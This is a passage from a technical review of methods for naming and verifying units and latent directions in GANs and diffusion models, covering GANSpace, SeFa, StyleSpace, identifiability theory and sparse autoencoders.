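*ContraCLIP* (2022) takes two contrasting sentences from the user and searches along a curved path between them. In tests on Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2, it produced longer and less entangled edits than StyleCLIP. *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) finds the main ways in which portraits or cars vary in CLIP's space, names them automatically and transfers them to StyleGAN, so the user doesn't need to supply a phrase.

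| Method | What receives a name | Source of the words | Tested on a generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Directions | People's descriptions | Yes: BigGAN |
| MILAN | Units | A network trained on people's descriptions | Yes: BigGAN |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | Units | A word list that CLIP scores | No |
| Patashnik and colleagues | Directions made of style channels | The user | Yes: StyleGAN2 |
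| *ContraCLIP* | Paths through the latent space | The user | Yes: Progressive GAN, StyleGAN2 |
| *CLIP2StyleGAN* | Directions | CLIP | Yes: StyleGAN |

### Verifying a name that a machine proposed

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test each proposed name for a neuron on new images, because a fluent description can still be wrong. They first select neurons in a classifier that respond much more strongly to some images than to most others. They group the image patches that activate a neuron most and use CLIP to choose two names for each group from a fixed list. They then generate pictures of each named concept with a text-to-image model. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one neuron, the rate was 98% for "curly dense coat" and 26% for "small round beards".

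Ji and colleagues report an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for *CLIP-Dissect*. But they discard every name that scores below the initial average and then average the rest, which would raise the figure even if no name had improved. Without that step the average was 73%, which is still raised by leaving out neurons with no clear preference. With no selection, grouping or verification, it was 46%. All the tests were on classifiers.

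The activation rate also doesn't reveal when a name is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. Among six test images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. The name "dog" would get a perfect activation rate because both dogs activate the neuron, even though the name leaves out the cat.

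| Proposed name | Images of the concept that activate the neuron | Activating images that show the concept | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

The first column is the activation rate, which is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet" alike. The second column is what people judge when they look at a neuron's strongest images, and it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or doubling their number. A reliable score should fall in both cases, but only five did, including IoU and ordinary correlation. Drawing more pictures of dogs doesn't solve the problem, because they don't show what else activates the neuron.

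The pictures may also be unrepresentative. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared real and generated images of 41 concepts by using each set to fit a concept vector in several classifiers. For three image generators, the average cosine between the vectors from real images and those from generated images was between 0.54 and 0.59. For cast iron, one generator's images gave a cosine of only 0.16.

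Lack of variety seems to be a large part of the problem. Measured with CLIP, real images of a concept had an average similarity of 0.74 to one another. The generated images were much more alike, at 0.86 to 0.91, and their similarity to the real images was 0.67 to 0.71. A neuron that responds only to the most typical version of a concept could therefore pass the test easily.

Sen Sarma and colleagues use photographs from the web instead. They confirm a name if at least 80% of the photographs found for it activate the neuron and the neuron responds significantly more strongly to them than to other photographs. This avoids the weaker responses they measured for generated images, but the 80% rule is still based on an activation rate, so it would accept "dog" as a name for the pet neuron.

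### How to verify a unit inside a generator

A generator's units don't take images as input, so researchers can't show a unit a picture of a lamp and see whether it responds. They could convert photographs of lamps into latent codes and record the unit's activity for each code, but this works only for photographs that the generator can reproduce accurately. The photographs it can't reproduce would tend to show unusual lamps, which are the ones most needed for the test.

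A more direct test is to change the unit's value and check whether the picture changes as expected from the unit's name. Suppose a generator has a unit that draws both dogs and cats. Researchers raise its value in random images, at positions where an animal could plausibly appear. They show people the images before and after the change and ask them to choose between the proposed name and several alternatives. If the proposed name is "dog", people will see cats appear too and can tell that the name is too narrow, an error that the activation rate misses in classifiers.

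Every dog and cat also counts as an animal, so this test can't rule out "animal". To test that label, researchers would switch the unit off in images of many different animals. If dogs and cats disappear while horses and birds remain, "animal" is probably too broad. The result isn't conclusive, because other units may produce horses and birds without this one. Switching off the unit together with others that have similar labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

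As in the matching test for human descriptions, the wrong answers should be close alternatives: broader and narrower names, and the names of units active in similar places. The forced values should also come from images the generator makes normally.

CLIP could replace the human judges, since the relevance formula from *StyleCLIP* already measures whether an intervention moves an image towards a phrase. But CLIP shouldn't score names that it generated, because it could make the same mistake twice. Oikarinen and colleagues considered only explanations of what activates a unit, so their list of reliable scores doesn't cover tests of what a unit produces.

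### The describer's vocabulary and biases

MILAN can in principle generate any sentence, but it reuses a small set of words. When trained only on classifiers, it used 202 different words to describe all 8,736 BigGAN units, whereas people used 1,147 for the 1,536 units in one BigGAN layer. UPerNet's label set has over 300 object classes, so it could give those units more distinct names than MILAN did.

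CLIP adds associations it learned from the web. In an example from Patashnik and colleagues, a user types "grey hair" and only the hair changes when the relevance threshold is high, but wrinkles appear and the face changes shape when it is lowered. Since the method tests each channel separately, a channel that adds wrinkles without changing the hair can qualify only if CLIP treats wrinkles as partial evidence of grey hair. Like the age classifier that responded to glasses, CLIP would then be mixing two attributes that the generator may keep separate. The method is also unreliable for phrases that match few of the images CLIP learned from.

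People also have habits of description. All the workers who described BigGAN's directions were in the United States, and half of the common attribute terms concerned colour or light. One of the four scenes was a medina, the old quarter of a North African city. Schwettmann and colleagues give making such a market more "festive" as an example of a change somebody might want, but Moroccans and Americans may not agree on what makes a market festive. Asking people in Morocco to describe the same pairs of images, then comparing the two groups' directions for each word, would show how much of the vocabulary depends on who supplied it.

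## Comparing labelled search with unsupervised discovery

Most of the methods described so far start with a word or a set of examples and look for a matching part of the generator. Unsupervised discovery first searches the generator for directions that matter by some mathematical standard, and then people name the ones they can. None of the standards in use measures what a person would notice.

Suppose a face generator has a latent code of two numbers, where the first controls only age and the second only glasses. An ideal method would return the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A poor one might return (1, 1), which ages the face and adds glasses, and (1, −1), which ages the face and removes them.

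### Directions of greatest variation

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA). This standard technique finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. For StyleGAN, they draw many random vectors, convert them to intermediate codes $w$ and apply PCA to the codes. The first component is

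$$n_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert n\rVert = 1} \; n^\top \Sigma_w\, n$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the codes. BigGAN has no intermediate code, and its random vectors vary equally in every direction, so PCA on them would find nothing. There, they apply PCA to the output of the first linear layer and use regression to find a latent direction for each component.

In a StyleGAN2 face generator, the first component mainly changes gender, while the second mixes gender with head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers rotates the head with little other change. In all the generators examined, large changes in layout and viewpoint came only from about the first 20 components. For StyleGAN2, the first 100 of the 512 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance.

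PCA finds the directions in which the codes vary most. These need not match the variation people notice, and they merge attributes that occur together. In the two-number example, if age and glasses each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.4, the first component points along (1, 1), with a variance of 1.4, and the second along (1, −1), with a variance of 0.6. Any positive correlation, however small, gives the same two directions.

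Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced SeFa, which needs no sample of codes. The first step that a generator applies to its latent code is usually a linear formula, $y = Az + b$. Moving the code by $n$ therefore changes $y$ by $An$, whatever the starting image. SeFa looks for the directions that make this change largest:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n\rVert = 1} \lVert A n\rVert^2$$

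The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues, and computing them takes less than a second. For StyleGAN, $A$ is the matrix that converts the intermediate code into styles, for one layer or several stacked together. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the generator's weights, and GANSpace as PCA on its codes.

SeFa ranks directions by how strongly the next layer responds, which can also differ from what people see. In StyleGAN2, a direction that scaled all of a layer's styles by the same factor could have a large $\lVert An\rVert$, but the network would then divide out the change. SeFa can also miss features that people easily notice. It found no separate direction for glasses in a Progressive GAN, which Shen and Zhou explain by saying that glasses are not a large variation by this measure.

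### Directions that are easy to distinguish

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, learn the directions by training a matrix $D$, whose $K$ columns are the directions, together with a second network called the reconstructor. The generator stays fixed.

1. Draw a random code $z$, one of the $K$ directions and a shift $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
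2. Generate one image from $z$ and another from the shifted code.
3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which estimates the direction $k$ and the shift $\varepsilon$.
4. Adjust the directions and the reconstructor to reduce the error.

$$\min_{D,R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{\text{cl}}(k,\hat k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|\big]$$

The first term penalises choosing the wrong direction. The second prevents directions that turn every image into the same picture, because the size of the shift would then be impossible to estimate.

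This training makes directions easy to distinguish, but it does not make them meaningful. In the two-number example, a reconstructor could learn to distinguish (1, 1) from (1, −1) perfectly. In Voynov and Babenko's control, which used a generator of anime faces, a reconstructor trained on random directions identified the right one 85% of the time, yet human raters found none of those directions interpretable.

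Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, compare changes inside the generator instead of in the finished images. Let $f_i^k$ be the change in a chosen layer's output when direction $k$ shifts code $z_i$. The loss for that shift is

$$\ell_i^k = -\log \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq k} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau\big)}$$

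where sim is the cosine and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The numerator grows when one direction has the same effect on different images, and the denominator grows when different directions have similar effects. This is a form of contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. A small network can also compute a different shift for each starting code, whereas the other three methods use fixed directions.

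The objective scores directions by how consistently each one changes a single layer's features and how much those changes differ between directions. Suppose the directions for age and glasses change the features by equal amounts and at right angles to each other. Their sum and difference, (1, 1) and (1, −1), then also produce changes that are equal in size and at right angles. The loss is therefore the same for both pairs, so the objective doesn't favour the pair that people have words for.

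### What each approach can and cannot find

The best argument for unsupervised search is that it finds things nobody thought to list. Voynov and Babenko found a direction in BigGAN that turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. They used it to label images automatically, by shifting each generated image along the direction and marking the pixels that turned white as background. On a standard set of real photographs, a segmentation network trained on these labels had a mean error per pixel of 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as competitive with other methods that use only image-level class labels. Yüksel and colleagues also found a background-removal direction in BigGAN using a different objective, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one search.

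GANSpace revealed associations that a generator had learned from its training data. Making a car sportier tends to place it on an open road, while making it more of a family car places it in woods or city streets. The direction for wrinkles ages adults but has almost no effect on children. A microphone tends to appear in front of the face at the male end of the gender direction, and someone working through a list of facial attributes would have no reason to look for one.

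Unsupervised discovery leaves a person to inspect the directions it finds. With GANSpace, a user can apply any of the first 100 components to any consecutive run of StyleGAN2's 18 layers, which makes 17,100 possible edits. Many directions also have little effect on the image. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to assess the top 50 SeFa directions for several groups of layers. In the first two layers of a car generator, no more than 10 of the 50 produced a change that people called obvious or meaningful.

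Published counts of meaningful directions can include doubtful cases and duplicates. Yüksel and colleagues showed 100 people the effects of 32 BigGAN directions and report that participants found about 80% meaningful, but that figure counts every direction that participants did not reject. On average, they answered "yes" for 14.4 directions (45%), "maybe" for 10.0 and "no" for 6.2. Voynov and Babenko report that raising the number of BigGAN directions from 15 to 120 increased the number that raters could interpret from 5 to 83, but they warn that larger sets often repeat the same direction.

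A user who needs a particular concept may not find it through unsupervised discovery. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (Vali and Bäckström, 2024) compares directions for a StyleGAN2 face generator and lists none for age from GANSpace and none for gender from LatentCLR. Yet Yüksel and colleagues had tested a GANSpace direction for age on the same kind of generator, so whether a direction is found can depend on who inspects the results.

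Labelled search has the opposite strengths. A researcher can ask for glasses, get a candidate and measure how well it works, so a failure is visible. But the search can't return a concept that nobody asked for. Shen and Zhou found directions for several hairstyles without labels, whereas a method built on yes-or-no attributes would need a separate classifier for each style.

### Attribute Dependency

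To compare edits from different methods, Wu and colleagues introduced a score called Attribute Dependency in *StyleSpace Analysis*. It measures how much the other attributes change when somebody edits one of them. They start with images that show little of the target attribute, such as grey hair. For each method, they search for the step size that changes the target classifier's score by a fixed amount, between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation. This puts all the methods on an equal footing. They then record the changes in the scores of the other attributes:

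$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the target attribute, $k$ is the number of other attributes (30 in this test), $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the score for attribute $i$, and $\sigma(l_i)$ is that score's standard deviation over many generated images. (The paper prints the formula without the absolute value bars, which are needed to keep increases and decreases from cancelling.) A second version, max-AD, uses the largest change instead of the average. Both are worth reporting, because the average can hide a large change in one attribute. If a lipstick edit shifts the gender score by 0.6 standard deviations and does not change the other 29 attributes, mean-AD is only 0.02 but max-AD is 0.6.

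Wu and colleagues measured 3,000 images for each of three attributes: gender, grey hair and lipstick. Single style channels had a lower mean-AD than both InterFaceGAN and GANSpace at every edit strength, and a lower max-AD. They also changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face recognition network. In the example pictures, GANSpace's grey-hair direction aged the rest of the face, and InterFaceGAN's added wrinkles.

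This is good evidence that single style channels make cleaner edits for these three attributes. It is weaker evidence about labels, because InterFaceGAN also uses labels and still did worse. The methods search different spaces in different ways, so a fairer test of labels would compare labelled and unlabelled searches of the same style channels. Every method had a direction for each of the three attributes, and StyleSpace had a single channel for each, so the result doesn't extend to attributes such as "chubby", for which no single channel is known.

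### Other head-to-head results

Voynov and Babenko compared their learned directions with random directions and with the coordinate axes of the latent space (moving along an axis changes one number in the code). Eleven raters with a background in machine learning judged whether each direction worked consistently and changed a single, easily interpreted factor.

| | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces (Progressive GAN) | ImageNet (BigGAN) |
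|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstructor accuracy** | | | | |
| Random directions | 46% | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Coordinate axes | 48% | 89% | 82% | 66% |
| Learned directions | 88% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| **Judged interpretable** | | | | |
| Random directions | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Coordinate axes | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
| Learned directions | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

Training always made the directions easier to distinguish, but it clearly improved interpretability only for digits and anime faces. For celebrity faces, the learned directions did barely better than random ones. The percentages also don't measure variety. In BigGAN, most of the interpretable random directions changed the geometry, always by zooming, whereas the learned directions also changed colour and texture.

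Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on a Progressive GAN by moving 2,000 faces along each direction and scoring them again. The target score rose by similar amounts for pose (0.51 with SeFa and 0.53 with InterFaceGAN) and gender (0.55 and 0.59). SeFa was weaker for age (0.34 against 0.50) and had larger side effects. Its gender direction raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN. SeFa's scores for glasses are identical to its scores for gender, so the two labels seem to refer to the same direction. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction also affected gender, raising the gender score by 0.37 and the glasses score by only 0.24.

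SeFa did somewhat better than GANSpace in a separate test on StyleGAN, where people preferred its edits 59% of the time.

Further training without labels can reduce the side effects. In *Self-supervised Enhancement of Latent Discovery in GANs*, Sreelatha, Kappiyath and Sumitra (2022) start with directions from another method and shift one code by two random mixtures of them. A network compares the two resulting images and estimates which has been moved further along each direction. Training adjusts both the network and the directions to make these estimates more accurate. They score the result by editing faces for five attributes, squaring the changes in all the classifier scores, and dividing the total for the intended attributes by the total for the others, so a higher score means smaller side effects relative to the intended change.

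| Directions in a Progressive GAN | Intended changes relative to side effects | Edited faces that a recognition network matched to the original |
|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 0.64 | 61% |
| SeFa after further training | 7.77 | 97% |
| Voynov and Babenko | 1.43 | 73% |
| Voynov and Babenko after further training | 3.73 | 94% |

SeFa's ratio is low partly because it found no glasses direction, so its gender direction again stood in for glasses and was counted twice. Without the glasses row, SeFa's ratio would be about 1.2, still far below 7.77. The improved directions also included a usable one for glasses. Shen and Zhou's figures for InterFaceGAN give a ratio of about 3.5. The comparison is rough because the studies used different classifiers, but it suggests that directions found without labels can be about as clean as directions fitted to labels.

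Vali and Bäckström more recently compared their own method with SeFa and GANSpace on StyleGAN2. Their method fits a chain of points through the latent space and uses the segments between neighbouring points as directions. They moved 1,000 codes along each direction in 20 steps either way and correlated the step number with seven measured attributes. For gender, their method had the highest share of correlation with the intended attribute, at 0.87, compared with 0.74 for SeFa and 0.63 for GANSpace. But for head rotation, GANSpace led with 0.76 and their method scored 0.58.

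Most surprisingly, GANSpace's "smile" direction had a share of 0.005 for smiling and 0.53 for age. Yüksel and colleagues had found that moving one way along GANSpace's smile direction raised the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.99, and moving the other way lowered it to 0.05. The results may differ because of how far each study moved along the direction. At the end of Vali and Bäckström's range, GANSpace's smile edits retained an identity score of only 0.29 out of 1, so many of the measured faces were probably far from normal. Correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a slight but steady drift in age counts as much as a large, steady one.

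### Weaknesses in the measurements

In most of these comparisons, the scores come from classifiers trained on CelebA labels, the same kind that InterFaceGAN and StyleSpace used to find their directions. An edit that puts a microphone in front of the face therefore has no effect on Attribute Dependency unless the microphone changes the score for a labelled attribute. One visible side effect may also count several times, since making a face more masculine can change the scores for gender, sideburns and goatee.

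If a labelled search and the measure used to evaluate it share a bias, the evaluation can miss an error. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a direction, learned by a classifier of youth, that seems to mix old age with masculinity. If a supervised method learned such a direction and a similar classifier scored it, the masculine features would raise its score for ageing the face. An unsupervised direction that changed only age would score lower.

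The bias can also work against the supervised method. Suppose the lipstick classifier responds partly to gender. An edit that feminises the whole face then reaches the required score with little lipstick, while an edit that changes only the lips needs a larger step. This bias would make a clean edit look worse, so it could not explain the StyleSpace result. A single style channel also usually acts on a small part of the image, so large unlisted side effects are less likely than with a direction that changes every layer.

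Vali and Bäckström used several networks trained on other data, including one for age, race and gender and another for head position. They also asked 20 people to rank the edits by how convincing they were and how well they preserved everything else. The rankings did not always match the networks' measurements. For smiles, SeFa had a higher share of correlation than their method (0.46 against 0.40), but people preferred their method. People can react to changes that no classifier measures, but a ranking doesn't show which changes they reacted to.

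Another way to avoid the problem is to use images whose factors are known. Sreelatha and colleagues tested their method on 3D Shapes, a set of simple computer-drawn scenes with six factors, such as wall colour and object size. For each factor, they measured how much more information the best direction carried about it than the second best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.22 to 0.45 for SeFa's directions and from 0.14 to 0.21 for Voynov and Babenko's. This supports the claim that the further training helps, but faces have many more factors, and nobody has a full list of them.

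Researchers could show people face images before and after an edit and ask them to describe everything that changed, as Schwettmann and colleagues did with BigGAN images. Counting the unintended changes would give a version of Attribute Dependency that doesn't need a fixed list of attributes.

### Why the data alone cannot single out the factors

The unsupervised methods all had trouble distinguishing (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (1, 1) and (1, −1). *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that, without further assumptions, any method that learns only from the data has this problem.

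Suppose two or more independent factors $z$ determine the images. Then, by the theorem, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, yet every number in $f(z)$ depends on every number in $z$. The images could have come from either set of factors. A description that separates the factors in $z$ must mix those in $f(z)$, and no one can tell from the images alone which set is the real one.

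A two-dimensional Gaussian makes this easy to see. Let age $a$ and glasses $g$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(a,g) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(a^2+g^2)/2}$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the codes is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{a+g}{\sqrt 2} \qquad\qquad v = \frac{a-g}{\sqrt 2}$$

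The new numbers $u$ and $v$ are also independent and standard normal. A second generator could take $u$ and $v$, convert them back to $a$ and $g$, and run the first generator. It would make the same faces equally often, so a researcher couldn't tell which generator had made a set of faces, even with an unlimited supply of them. But raising $u$ in the second generator makes a face older and adds glasses, while each number in the first generator controls one attribute.

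The theorem also applies to distributions that aren't rotationally symmetric. If the factors are uniformly distributed, for example, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate the pair and convert the result back.

Locatello and colleagues also used six methods to train more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven collections of mostly simple images. These models learn to compress images into a code and rebuild them. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The well-disentangled models also seemed impossible to pick out without labels for the true factors.

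### What the theorem leaves open for a trained GAN

A researcher who has a trained GAN can examine its weights as well as its images, and generators that produce the same images can have different weights. SeFa uses the weights to find edits. Let $R$ be the rotation that turns $(a, g)$ into $(u, v)$. The second generator's first linear step then has the weights $AR^{-1}$ instead of $A$. If SeFa returns the direction $n$ for the first generator, it returns $Rn$ for the second, and the two directions change the picture in exactly the same way. The rotation does not affect which edits SeFa finds, because SeFa selects them by the response of the weights. People may or may not have a name for those edits.

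A generator's design can also favour some directions over others. Random vectors in BigGAN and Progressive GAN have no preferred axes, just like the round cloud. Yet Voynov and Babenko's raters could interpret 66% of BigGAN's coordinate axes, compared with only 19% of random directions. In Progressive GAN, the axes did no better than random directions. A likely reason is that BigGAN feeds different parts of the code to different layers, while Progressive GAN's first layer mixes all the numbers in the code. StyleGAN's style channels have an even more specific role, since each scales one feature map. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes the general point that the theorem doesn't account for such structure and that some models may naturally settle on a disentangled solution.

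Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates of StyleGAN's intermediate codes were nearly independent but not Gaussian. If the codes are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover those factors, whereas PCA only finds axes of large variance. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) report in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* that replacing PCA with ICA in GANSpace gave better and less entangled edits.

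*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that independent factors can be identified from data if the pixel changes caused by any two factors are at right angles, meaning that their cosine is zero. The paper presents this as a challenge to the impossibility result, but the right-angle condition is the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues had called for. When every factor changes the image equally strongly, the result reduces to the condition for linear ICA, which two Gaussian factors fail to meet. A face generator may not satisfy the right-angle condition, because glasses and wrinkles both change pixels around the eyes.

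### Which approach for which task

Labelled search is the better choice for auditing a known concept. For example, an auditor can test whether a generator ties grey hair to gender by checking a sample of the labels, searching for the responsible style channel or direction, and measuring the gender score before and after an edit. An unsupervised method might never return a grey-hair direction, and failing to find one would not show whether the generator links the two.

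Unsupervised search is the better place to start with an unfamiliar generator. SeFa takes seconds, and GANSpace orders its components by size, so inspecting the first 20 to 100 covers the largest variations. GANSpace also works on newer designs. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) uses it to edit images from a GAN built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Once researchers find something interesting, such as the microphone, they can collect labels for it and measure how often it appears.

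People who edit images may care more about the result than about how they found the direction. A single style channel is the best first choice if one controls the attribute they want to change, because it has the fewest measured side effects. For hairstyles and other attributes without a classifier, browsing components or typing a phrase into StyleCLIP may work better. Age is difficult for both approaches. In Vinod's comparison on a 3D-aware GAN, InterFaceGAN's age edit changed the person's identity, while GANSpace's left the face looking young.

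Neither approach can show that every concept in a generator has been found. A labelled search can find only the concepts in its label set. Any intermediate code is a combination of GANSpace's 512 components, but those components need not match concepts. In the example, any code is likewise a combination of $u$ and $v$, and neither of those is age or glasses. A random sample of units or directions, like the one proposed for estimating coverage, supports only a narrower claim. Claims that a concept is absent need even more care. SeFa found no direction for glasses in a Progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces, but Sreelatha and colleagues produced one through further training.

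## Labelling the internal features of diffusion models

The GANs in the previous sections make an image in one pass, so a unit has one feature map per image. A diffusion model runs the same network many times and removes some noise each time, so a unit may play different roles at different steps. Most current diffusion models also take a written prompt, which means human words already shape the image before anyone labels a unit.

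### One network, many steps

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix an image $x_0$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;n$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so noise replaces the image. The network learns to estimate $n$ from $x_t$. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and runs perhaps 50 times, each time removing part of the noise it estimates. The coarse layout forms early and the details late.

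A text-to-image model learns from images with captions. Its cross-attention layers let each position in the image draw on the words of the prompt. Many models also use guidance, which means running the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

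Here $\epsilon$ is the noise estimate and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. A unit in such a model produces 100 feature maps for a single image over 50 steps.

It is also less clear where to look for concepts. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates, including the numbers that represent the prompt, the compressed image that many models denoise instead of pixels, and the network's internal features.

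### The prompt as a label

Unlike an ordinary GAN, a text-to-image diffusion model learns from captions which words go with which pictures. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), early interpretability researchers used cross-attention maps to trace regions of an image back to words in the prompt, which gives a rough segmentation without a separate segmentation model.

The prompt also makes it harder to verify a unit's label. Suppose a unit is active wherever a dog will appear. It may represent the animal's appearance, or it may only carry the word "dog" from the prompt to the place where later layers draw the animal. Both kinds of unit would have the same IoU with "dog" in images whose prompts mention dogs. To tell them apart, researchers need to use a model that takes no prompt, or give the model an empty prompt or one that asks for something else.

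### The bottleneck as a latent space

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a coarse grid in stages and then enlarges it again. The coarsest layer is the bottleneck, and its features at all denoising steps together form h-space. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) showed that changing these features can edit an image in a meaningful way without retraining the model. They described each edit in words and used CLIP to find the change $\Delta h_t$ that produced it, so each change had a name from the start. They report that the method worked on models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits.

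Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, searched the same space with and without labels. Their main model generates celebrity faces and takes no prompt, so it is a close counterpart to the face GANs. Its bottleneck has 512 feature maps of 8×8, the same shape as layer4 of the Progressive GAN, but the diffusion model computes a new set at every denoising step.

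The unlabelled search applied PCA to the features at each denoising step and joined matching components across steps into single directions. Some of these directions controlled pose, smiling, gender and age, while random directions of the same size barely changed the image. A second method, which searched for the changes with the largest effect on a single image, found more local edits, such as closing the eyes, that also worked on other faces. The principal components were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms than in models of faces, probably partly because the training faces are all aligned in the same way.

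For the labelled search, a classifier trained on CelebA scored generated faces for each attribute. The direction is the average difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

In the example pictures, a few labelled faces were enough to find a smile direction in the bottleneck, but the same method needed more than 200 to get a similar result from the starting noise.

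These directions were badly entangled, so Haas and colleagues used the subtraction that Shen and colleagues had introduced for GANs. They measured the result with CLIP over ten rounds of 100 faces.

| Edit | Intended change, before | Largest side effect, before | Intended change, after | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
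| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before the subtraction, three of the five edits changed another attribute more than the one they were named after, but none did afterwards. However, the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to almost as much as its effect on glasses. As in StyleGAN, directions at right angles can still have side effects. The edits were evaluated with a different network from the one used to choose the examples, which is a strength of the test.

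The bottleneck determines only part of the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck features of two images and kept everything else fixed, the people's gender changed but the backgrounds stayed the same. The U-Net's skip connections carry finer information around the bottleneck, so some of what the model represents never passes through it.

### Rewriting activations with a sparse dictionary

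Directions for age or smiling cover only a few of the things a text-to-image model can draw. Looking at single units doesn't solve this, because many units respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a direction across several units.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts: stripes as (1, 0), lace as (0, 1) and palm leaves as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is active for both stripes and palm leaves, so neither name is right for it. A dictionary with three entries can give each concept its own entry. The activation (0.7, 0.7) could then mean palm leaves, or stripes and lace together at 0.7 each. Interpreting it with the fewest active entries gives palm leaves. That would be wrong for a striped lace curtain, so the method relies on such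 combinations being rare.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of this kind. The encoder converts a layer's output $h$ at one position into a list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b))\big) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that feature $i$ adds to the layer's output. Training minimises

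$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$$

where $e = h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error and $\hat e$ is an attempt to rebuild that error from features that have not been active for a long time. The second term keeps features from falling permanently out of use. These are the settings that Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used with 1,280 units, 5,120 features and $k$ of 10 or 20.

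The loss uses no concept labels, so this is unsupervised discovery. Unsupervised discovery needs an assumption to prefer one description of the data over another, and here the assumption is sparsity.

### Naming thousands of features

A trained dictionary is a numbered list. Three studies used three kinds of network to attach words to it.

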